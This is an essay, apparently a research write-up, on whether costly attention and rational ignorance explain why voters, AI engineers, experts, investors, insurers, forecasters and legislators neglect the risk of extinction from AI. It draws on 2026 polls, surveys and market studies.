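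The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* attributes complacency to unrealistic optimism and motivated reasoning as well as a lack of examples, and argues that it can spread through a group once members start to assure each other that nothing can go badly wrong. It also suggests that vivid examples could be the remedy. But Ganguly warns that frightening people about a disease may put them off getting tested. A danger has to feel fairly real before anyone can dread reading about it, so a vivid example that makes one person pay attention could make another look away. If an experimenter adds such an example to a free summary and the number of readers stays the same, the example may have had no effect, or it may have attracted some people and driven away as many others. Letting people pay a dollar to skip the summary would help show which happened.

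## Does costly attention explain the public's neglect of AI risk?

Most Americans say they worry about AI, so people who have never heard of the danger or who reject it outright can explain only part of the neglect. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Far fewer treat AI as a reason to vote one way or the other.

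AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, just before the congressional elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. In the Associated Press article *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (Peoples and Sanders, 2026), a Georgia voter said, "We can barely afford anything." Such money worries probably help explain why AI ranked lower.

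Still, 35% is far from indifference, though the figure is high partly because the question let people name as many issues as they liked. They chose more than three of those five on average. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that counted only each person's top two issues, AI's share was 6% (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
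|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| The Argument, May to June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument, May to June | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |

In Jain's survey, voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI in their top two. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

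The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI that high didn't think extinction likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs or something else, so even the 6% overstates how many people vote with a catastrophe in mind.

The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. A voter can care about extinction and still name her rent and health insurance first. Some of the 27% may have given little thought to the word "likely", since the answer committed them to nothing. But if even half of them meant it, many people neglect AI risk for some reason other than not knowing about it.

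### Is the subject too hard to follow?

If learning about AI risk takes too much effort, people should either be unaware of the danger or know little about it beyond the basic claim. Polls show that most people are aware of the danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to what the specialists fear. The basic claim fits into a headline, so Downs's voter would hear it on the car radio without seeking it out.

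Learning the rest would take Ruth an hour. She would need to know why a machine might turn against the people who built it, how soon this could happen and whether any proposed law would prevent it. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey didn't know one of the central ideas in the argument for AI risk, so probably few voters do.

People may also worry most about whichever version of the danger is easiest to understand. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anyone who has heard of terrorism can grasp the first, but the second takes some explaining. Costly attention would produce this preference, but so would a considered judgement that people are the bigger threat, and the poll didn't ask for reasons.

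Chatbots should have made AI risk easier to learn about, since Ruth could ask one for a summary and get it within a minute. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. If effort were the only obstacle to political knowledge, we would expect more people to use AI in these ways.

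But a chatbot's summary saves time only for someone who trusts it. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, 76% said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). If Ruth has to check what the chatbot tells her about AI's dangers, she hasn't saved the hour. Labow's figures also cover every issue in the election, so they are only weak evidence about AI.

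Costly attention therefore explains quite well why people's knowledge of AI risk is shallow. It explains less well why the quarter of voters who already expect extinction don't rank AI higher. They have learned what should alarm them, though they may not know what anyone could do about it.

### Would knowing more change a vote?

Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. So fewer than half saw one party as the better choice. By Downs's calculation, the others seem to have no reason to compare the parties on AI, since Ruth gains nothing by finding out which is better if both are equally bad.

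Distrust of both parties is a good reason for a selfish voter, or one in a safe state, not to study AI. But an altruist whose vote might count would have to be nearly certain that the parties don't differ. By the figures in the earlier catastrophe example, a mildly altruistic voter in a close state should spend a week studying if she sees even a 1 in 15 chance that they do. If a single hour improved her odds of choosing correctly by one percentage point, a 1 in 60 chance would be enough to justify that hour.

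The 39% are also hard to reconcile with Matějka and Tabellini's model, in which voters pay most attention to a policy when they expect the candidates to fall well short of what they want. According to Quinnipiac, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. According to the model, a voter who wants such policies and trusts neither party to deliver them should pay close attention to both. Downs's theory implies that she has little reason to pay attention to either. The predictions differ because Matějka and Tabellini assume that people pay attention as if their own vote decided the election.

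AI's low ranking fits Downs better, but it doesn't settle the matter. People can rank an issue low and still follow it, and they can distrust both parties without feeling powerless. Someone who expects nothing from either party may still believe that a letter to her senator would help, or that her union could win a say in how her employer uses AI. Polls with questions only about parties don't measure this sense of efficacy.

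Even a poll that asked the right question would not establish cause and effect. Suppose people who think they can influence AI policy know more about it. Their confidence may have led them to read, or their reading may have shown them what they could do. They may also be more politically active in general, which could explain both. A better test would be an experiment that told a randomly chosen half of a large group about a case in which letters from constituents changed an AI bill, then measured which half read more about the subject. If the half who heard about the case read more, doubt about their influence had been holding them back, although, as with Ruth's frightening article, having something useful to do could also have made the subject less upsetting.

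Jain has a different explanation for why the voters who expect extinction rank other things first. He thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. As evidence, he points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. If he is right, these voters don't feel the danger, which is different from deciding that it isn't worth studying. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change how much attention people give the danger.

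A crisis wouldn't necessarily show which explanation was right. If an AI system caused a deadly accident, people would see the danger more vividly, they would learn something about how likely it was, and politicians would probably offer them policies to vote for. Each of these changes would draw attention to AI.

### Where AI affects people's own lives

People can do more about a nearby building than about the future of humanity. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The count is CNBC's, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

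This supports the economic account less than it first appears to. A local vote is more likely to be decisive and the result affects the voter's own bills, but the private return is still very small. Suppose 3,000 people vote in Ruth's town and the less popular side has a 30% chance of winning. By Ord's formula, her vote has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding the result. If the data centre would add $20 a month to her electricity bill for ten years, a correct vote has that chance of saving her $2,400, which is worth about 48 cents. That is nearly fifty times what a selfish voter gets from a correct vote on the catastrophe policy, but at $25 an hour it pays for little more than a minute of her time.

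Concern for her neighbours makes the vote worth casting. If 3,000 other households would pay the same extra charge and she gives them a twentieth of the weight she gives herself, a correct vote is worth about $72. The same mild altruism made a correct vote on the catastrophe worth $150,000. On these numbers, someone who weighed the expected benefits would give far more thought to the catastrophe than to the data centre.

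A better explanation for the difference is that the local question is much easier. Ruth only has to vote yes or no on the policy itself. To vote against an AI catastrophe, she has to work out what would prevent one, which party would do it and whether that party means what it promises. Most of the effort goes into connecting the danger to a choice, and somebody else has already done that for the local ballot.

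People's stated reasons for opposing data centres are also local and easy to understand. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their own community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard. Opposition rose to 72% of adults in September. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor, told EconoTimes that AI's public acceptance is tested when it acquires a physical location.

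None of this shows that the voters had studied anything. A town can reject a data centre because residents dislike noise, distrust the developer or object to large buildings in general. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year, which would raise opposition everywhere, not just near data centres. Wider dislike of AI may also play a part, since ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found a majority for each view in its title. A few people may have voted no because they fear extinction and this was the only question about AI they had been asked.

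Students face a more personal choice about what to study. The number of undergraduates in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years the number fell by 18%, and graduate programmes lost 27% of their students. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), which reports these figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

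A student choosing a degree is almost ideally placed to use information. She is about to spend several years and a great deal of money, her decision matters whatever others decide, and she can choose nursing or accountancy instead if she dislikes what she learns. If AI is the cause, the fall suggests that people look into AI's effects when they can act on the answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs, which is consistent with this.

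People who already have jobs seem less concerned for themselves. In that Quinnipiac University poll, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, but eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that only 30% of employed adults worried it could make their own job obsolete. This could be wishful thinking. The two answers could also be consistent, since if AI eliminated one job in five, four workers in five would be right not to worry. Someone twenty years into a career can also do less in response to bad news about it than a student can.

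The enrolment figures may have other causes. Students may be copying each other, or reacting to layoffs that had more to do with interest rates than with AI. Graduate programmes recruit many foreign students, whose numbers also depend on visa rules. A student worried about her salary has learned something about AI's effect on employment, but she can infer almost nothing from that about whether AI could kill her. These cases support the claim that people attend to AI when they face a clear decision, but they don't show that the same people would attend to a catastrophe if they faced a clear decision about it.

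### What happens when people hear the argument?

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised the case for 13 minutes, discussed it for about 35 more with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. The event lasted about an hour, the same time Ruth's article would have taken her.

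*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if the companies developing it went largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
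|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all, and must have raised her estimate too for the totals to add up.)

The pattern is what one would expect if people were learning. Those who knew least changed their estimates most and gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts hardly changed theirs, presumably because they had already heard the material, and the two who lowered their estimates are too few to support a conclusion.

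The lecture doesn't show that the public would worry more if it had an hour for the subject, because people who spend an evening at a lecture with this title are evidently unlike those who scroll past the headline. Even the newcomers in the audience were already worried. Before the lecture the average estimate was about 50%, and Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people had heard and how high their estimates were. By comparison, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question.

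The lecture also had little instrumental value for these people as a guide to how worried to be, since hardly anyone would ignore a 50% chance of extinction but act on a 62% chance. It might have been more useful if it had told them what to do, but the survey had no questions about whether they had learned that or planned to do anything. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, but agreeing takes no more effort than telling a pollster one is worried. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement.

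The main speaker also argued for one conclusion, and he is one of the two people who wrote up the results. Kestin raised objections, but an equally practised speaker on the other side might have moved the newcomers just as far in the opposite direction, much as Scott Alexander was swayed first by Velikovsky and then by the rebuttals. If so, the study measured the lecture's persuasiveness, not how much people had been missing. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher figure after hearing Soares, even though the survey was anonymous.

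Randomised experiments avoid the problem of a keen audience. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them.

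Reading a few headlines takes seconds. If that is enough to raise people's concern, then the hour it takes to study the subject can't explain why concern is low, though it may explain why concern doesn't turn into anything more definite. However, Hoes and Gilardi's participants didn't have to decide whether to look at the headlines, and theories of costly attention are about that decision.

A direct test of the theories would start with people who had shown no interest in AI. Researchers could offer each person a summary of the risk, randomly varying whether it took a minute or an hour to read and whether it ended with something useful to do. They would record who opened it, then check three months later who had read more, changed a vote or written to anyone. If many more people opened the short version, effort had been stopping them. If length made little difference but a useful ending did,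 efficacy was the better explanation. If most people declined even a one-minute summary that ended with something useful to do, neither theory would explain much.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Perhaps people can worry about only so many things at once, and AI has to compete with rent and the war with Iran. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they start to worry more about one risk, they worry less about others, even if those are as serious as before. One of her examples is a study of Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they came to worry more about the climate.

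A limit on worry resembles the fixed budget of attention in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model. But Sims's theory doesn't require worry to be limited, because worry is a feeling and not a use of information-processing capacity. A person can fear two things at once without having studied either.

The covid pandemic let researchers test Weber's idea, since it gave nearly everyone a new worry at the same time. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. The surveys showed little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated climate change as a bigger threat than covid.

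Weber later co-authored a study that separated worry from attention. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change when they were paying more to covid. But those who worried more about covid also tended to worry more about climate change. This is roughly what one would expect from rational inattention, which limits how much people can follow but not how much they can worry about. The correlation between worries could also arise because some people are more prone to worry in general.

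American opinion in the autumn of 2026 looks similar. If the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac samples both represent the public well, at least 58% of Americans must be concerned that AI could threaten human survival and count the economy among the most important issues for their vote (73% and 85% can't overlap by less). People can evidently worry about both prices and AI, but a list of two top issues can include AI only if it leaves out something else.

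Worry about one AI risk could also crowd out worry about another. Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as reproducing biases against particular groups. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout.

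This is good evidence against a fixed pool of worry, because the groups were random and large enough to reveal even a modest trade-off. It is weaker evidence about attention, because the participants answered soon after reading and gave up nothing by expressing concern about both. Newspapers have limited space on their front pages, and a senator's staff can prepare for only so many hearings, so warnings about extinction might displace other AI problems in the press and the Senate even if they don't reduce readers' concern about those problems.

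If limited attention keeps AI low on voters' lists, AI should rise when other issues become less pressing. For example, if the war with Iran ended and prices stopped climbing, more voters should name AI among their top two issues, even if they had learned nothing new about it and felt no more able to influence it. If AI ranks low because voters feel unable to influence it, they would name some other issue instead.

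## Does it explain neglect by people who could act on AI risk?

Ruth can do almost nothing about AI risk, but some people build AI systems, insure the companies that use them or write the laws. If people neglect the danger because learning about it takes effort and they could do little with the knowledge, we would expect people with more influence, expertise or money at stake to neglect it less.

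Some people with a connection to AI have little influence. If Ruth sold $10,000 of shares in a chipmaker because of the danger, somebody else would buy them and the company would carry on as before.

An engineer at an AI company can affect the risk more than a voter can, though perhaps not much more. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year more there than she would elsewhere, and a year of her work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If she values her life at $10 million, the added risk to her life costs her the equivalent of $10. If she is selfish, learning more about the danger is unlikely to change her choice of job, so she has about as little reason to study it as a selfish voter does.

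If she also counts the other 8 billion people, at the same $10 million each, the expected harm is $80 billion. That outweighs her extra pay if she gives each stranger at least about 1/250,000 of the weight she gives herself. But the company would probably replace her with someone nearly as good. If leaving would therefore reduce the risk by only one in a billion, she would have to give each stranger about 1/270 of the weight she gives herself. Only a few people, such as company heads and senior politicians, could plausibly change the outcome by themselves.

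### Taking a risk one knows about

This reasoning explains both why the engineer might never learn about the danger and why she might carry on after learning about it. Only the first case involves inattention. If she knows the odds and takes the job for the money, a shorter or clearer article won't change her mind.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes two such people. One can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, but her own choice adds very little to the problem, so she saves the money. The other can launch the largest AI model yet or try to call off the launch. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens everybody. Calling off the launch would badly damage her career, and she cares a lot about humanity's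 future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career.

The second person knows about the danger but still has a strong reason to learn more. Suppose humanity's future is worth ten careers to her and she would lose three-tenths of a career by cancelling the launch. Cancelling would save a tenth of a career on average, less than she would lose, so she goes ahead. A test that showed for certain whether the model was dangerous would be worth almost a tenth of a career to her, because one time in a hundred she would cancel and save nearly ten. If such a test is available and she doesn't run it, her incentive to take the risk doesn't explain why.

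Competition could explain this neglect. If a rival would launch an equally dangerous model anyway, a company leader who cancelled hers would save nobody, so a safety test would be worth nothing to her. The leaders of AI companies may therefore feel as powerless as voters do, although a handful of companies could reach an agreement much more easily than 300 million citizens could.

Several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at between 5 and 50%. Neither rational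 ignorance nor radical ignorance can explain why people with such beliefs build AI.

Elon Musk had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but later decided that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that this sense of low efficacy plays a role but doubts that it is the main reason. It suggests that founders are optimistic by nature, that many of them don't believe in the danger deeply enough to feel it, and that people in the field have become used to enormous risks. Bridge engineers, by comparison, usually aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.

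If the last suggestion is right, these leaders resemble the person who reads a summary, understands it and does nothing because the danger doesn't feel real. The evidence for this is weak, because it is mostly their calm tone when they discuss extinction, and executives have other reasons to sound calm in interviews.

They may also have reasons to exaggerate. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Days after filing to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. A company could attach such conditions because it thought it could do little alone or because it didn't expect anyone to accept the offer.

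Some employees do act on what they know. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and that a colleague put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. The State of AI reports that the researcher considered the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. That complaint is about incentives, and even someone who had read everything about the danger could make it.

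### Why don't more AI experts know the arguments?

AI researchers can follow a technical argument far more easily than Ruth can, and they have more influence over what gets built. If people ignored AI risk only because learning about it takes effort and they can do little about it, these researchers should know the case for it well. But in Field's survey, only 21% of the experts knew the concept of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well.

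Field recruited most of the 111 participants from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

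Specialisation explains part of the ignorance. More than 40% of the experts had never heard of "Markov random fields", or knew only the name, although this is a standard topic in machine learning. Experts learn what their own work requires, and most can publish a good paper without knowing either this term or "instrumental convergence". People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means.

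Field suggests that experts may be unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Those who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that the catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Much of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the concepts far better than the others and whose average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship through which Field did the research. A few people who chose to work on AI safety because the risks worried them could produce such a correlation even if learning the concepts had never changed anyone's mind.

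The passages tested this more directly. If experts were unconcerned only because they hadn't come across the arguments, reading one should have worried them. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved in any group. Field wonders whether people were being defensive, but reasoned rejection would have the same result, since few people would give up a considered view after five minutes' reading. Only 87 people were left by then, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could also have missed a moderate effect.

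The survey offers little support for a financial motive. Experts in industry agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the risks (3.6 against 3.3), but the survey included only about 18 industry experts, so the difference could be due to chance. They agreed even less than academics that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, whereas a wish to protect their companies would probably have made them agree more.

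Specialisation and reasoned rejection therefore explain these results better than a wish not to know. Specialisation also reflects limited attention, because time spent on AI safety is taken from one's own field. But learning what instrumental convergence means takes only a few minutes, so most of these experts must have seen no use in learning it or not known it existed. A better survey would explain the idea in two sentences, ask the experts whether they already knew it under another name, and ask those who rejected it why.

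### Why can't investors bet on extinction?

Investors make money by noticing things before other people do, so they have a private reason to be right about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations should show up in the real interest rate, which is the interest on a loan after subtracting inflation. The standard formula is

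$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having money now, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how strongly people want to spend similar amounts in good and bad years. If AI is about to make everyone rich, g rises and people have less reason to save. If AI is about to kill everyone, ρ rises, because people won't be alive to spend their savings. In both cases people save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

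In a blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave transformative AI a 2 to 4% chance of arriving each year. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In their scenario, it would then either kill everyone or raise economic growth to 30% a year.

| What investors expect | Real interest rate over 30 years |
|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2.8% |
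| Transformative AI, with a 15% chance that it kills everyone | 5.9% |
| Transformative AI that is certainly safe | 5.8% |
| Transformative AI that certainly kills everyone | 6.3% |

The actual rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or the market was badly wrong. But even a rate of 6% wouldn't have shown whether investors expected wealth or extinction, since the model predicts nearly the same rate for both.

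Rates have risen since, but apparently not because of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate when the economy is running normally, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In the three-day periods around releases of important AI models, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

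*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025 and found a similar fall. Long-term interest rates on US government debt fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most after releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Investors therefore seem to pay attention to AI, but it is unclear what they conclude. In a simple model, falling rates mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, is less likely.

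The fall in interest rates has other possible interpretations. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), uses a model to show that AI could push the safe interest rate close to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11%. The average fall may also combine opposite reactions. Andrews and Farboodi cite work that found rates rose after releases of AI models whose weights anyone can download and fell after other releases. The direction of interest rates is therefore a poor guide to what investors believe about AI.

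The absence of a reaction is an even poorer guide to AI risk, because a bet on extinction can't pay out. If Ruth bought a contract that paid $1,000 when humanity died out, neither she nor the seller would be alive to settle it. She also couldn't protect herself by choosing different investments, since extinction would wipe out both stocks and bonds.

She could instead bet that interest rates will rise as other investors become frightened. This works only if they do so early enough for her to spend the winnings. If the catastrophe comes without warning, she loses money on the bet every year until she dies.

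Someone who expects extinction can gain by borrowing, even if the market never agrees with her. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year borrows $10 without interest and spends it now, expecting to repay only $5 on average. But lenders limit how much she can borrow, and she has to repay everything if she is wrong. A few worried people borrowing what their banks allow would hardly affect the interest rate.

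A moderate risk of extinction would be hard to detect in interest rates even if every investor believed in it. A 10% chance spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, so it would raise rates by roughly a third of a percentage point. The American 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably for reasons such as inflation and the war in Ukraine. A 25% chance within ten years would add nearly three points, so low rates are better evidence that investors don't expect a catastrophe very soon. They may still have given the question little thought, because a month spent studying extinction would mostly help an investor decide when to stop saving, while the same month spent on AI's effect on profits can earn them a great deal.

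### What have insurers noticed?

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a danger, and they have been attentive to AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposal covered any claim arising from AI. According to beSpacific's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, insurers worry most about correlated losses, which hit many customers at once. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

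Their customers have been slower. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that exclusions are spreading and that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. The economic theories explain this difference well. An insurer that studies AI lawsuits and saves $50 on each of 10,000 policies gains $500,000. A shopkeeper who spends an evening reading her own policy might gain $50. She may also not know that anything has changed, which would be radical ignorance.

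Reading the policy may not settle the question either. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

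An insurer that excludes AI losses also has less reason to keep studying AI. To price cover sensibly, it would have to estimate how often AI causes losses and how large they are, but once it excludes those losses, the estimates hardly affect its profits. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who expects some insurers to charge extra for the risk rather than exclude it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are already writing AI cover into their policies. Insurers that sell such cover will probably learn more about AI than those that refuse to.

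But these policies concern harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Insurance Journal cites a count showing that AI lawsuits increased nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Most such cases have been about matters like copyright, privacy and discrimination, and an insurer can study them without learning about the risk of extinction. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Limited liability weakens an insurer's incentive to prepare for losses that large.

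The behavior of investors and insurers thus supports the economic theories only for dangers that people survive. They follow AI because they have money at stake, but they have little financial reason to study a disaster that people would not survive, since money would then be useless.

### Does paying attention make forecasters accurate?

Forecasters spend hours on questions that most people skip, and many are proud of their records. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But he found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, underestimated AI progress about as badly as the public, and these two groups made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

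Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most people, predicted that AI models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

The superforecasters' mistake is hard to blame on inattention, because they had agreed to study the questions, and they had no obvious reason to fear the answers. Good forecasters often start from how fast things have changed in the past, which works well until something changes much faster. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped more than forecasting skill, since the experts came closer. Company leaders came closest, but they knew their own plans and had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress.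 In a slower period, a habit of predicting rapid progress might have made them the worst forecasters.

Todd scored predictions about AI's capabilities and revenue, not about whether it would kill people. But such forecasts affect how people judge the danger. Many of the experts in Field's survey, for example, thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. Someone who concludes this after careful thought has a reason for rejecting the argument, though it may rest on a bad forecast. More attention would help them only if it corrected the forecast, and the superforecasters' record suggests that it might not.

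### Do briefings change what officials do?

A legislator has far more influence than a voter. In a chamber of 101 members, if the other 100 were each equally likely to vote either way, her vote would have an 8% chance of deciding the result, compared with 1 in 10 million for a voter in a close national election. Real votes usually follow party lines, but a legislator can also propose a bill or question a minister. By Downs's reasoning, she should study AI risk carefully.

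She also has to deal with hospitals, taxes, war and her next election, so an hour of her attention is worth much more than an hour of Ruth's. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (Leticia García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings between the campaign group ControlAI and British politicians. Very few of the politicians were up to date on AI or its risks, but they accepted a briefing once somebody offered to do the reading for them, which fits an explanation based on scarce attention. But those who agreed to meet a campaign group may have been unusually interested in the subject, and the group had a reason to report that its meetings were useful.

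By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to the Guardian's *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* (2025). Signing a statement takes little effort, and without a comparison group of similar politicians who had no briefing, we cannot tell how many would have signed anyway.

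*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, included a comparison group. Mayors were willing to pay for research results and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In a separate experiment, telling mayors that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. These officials had lacked useful information, and a short briefing changed what some of them did.

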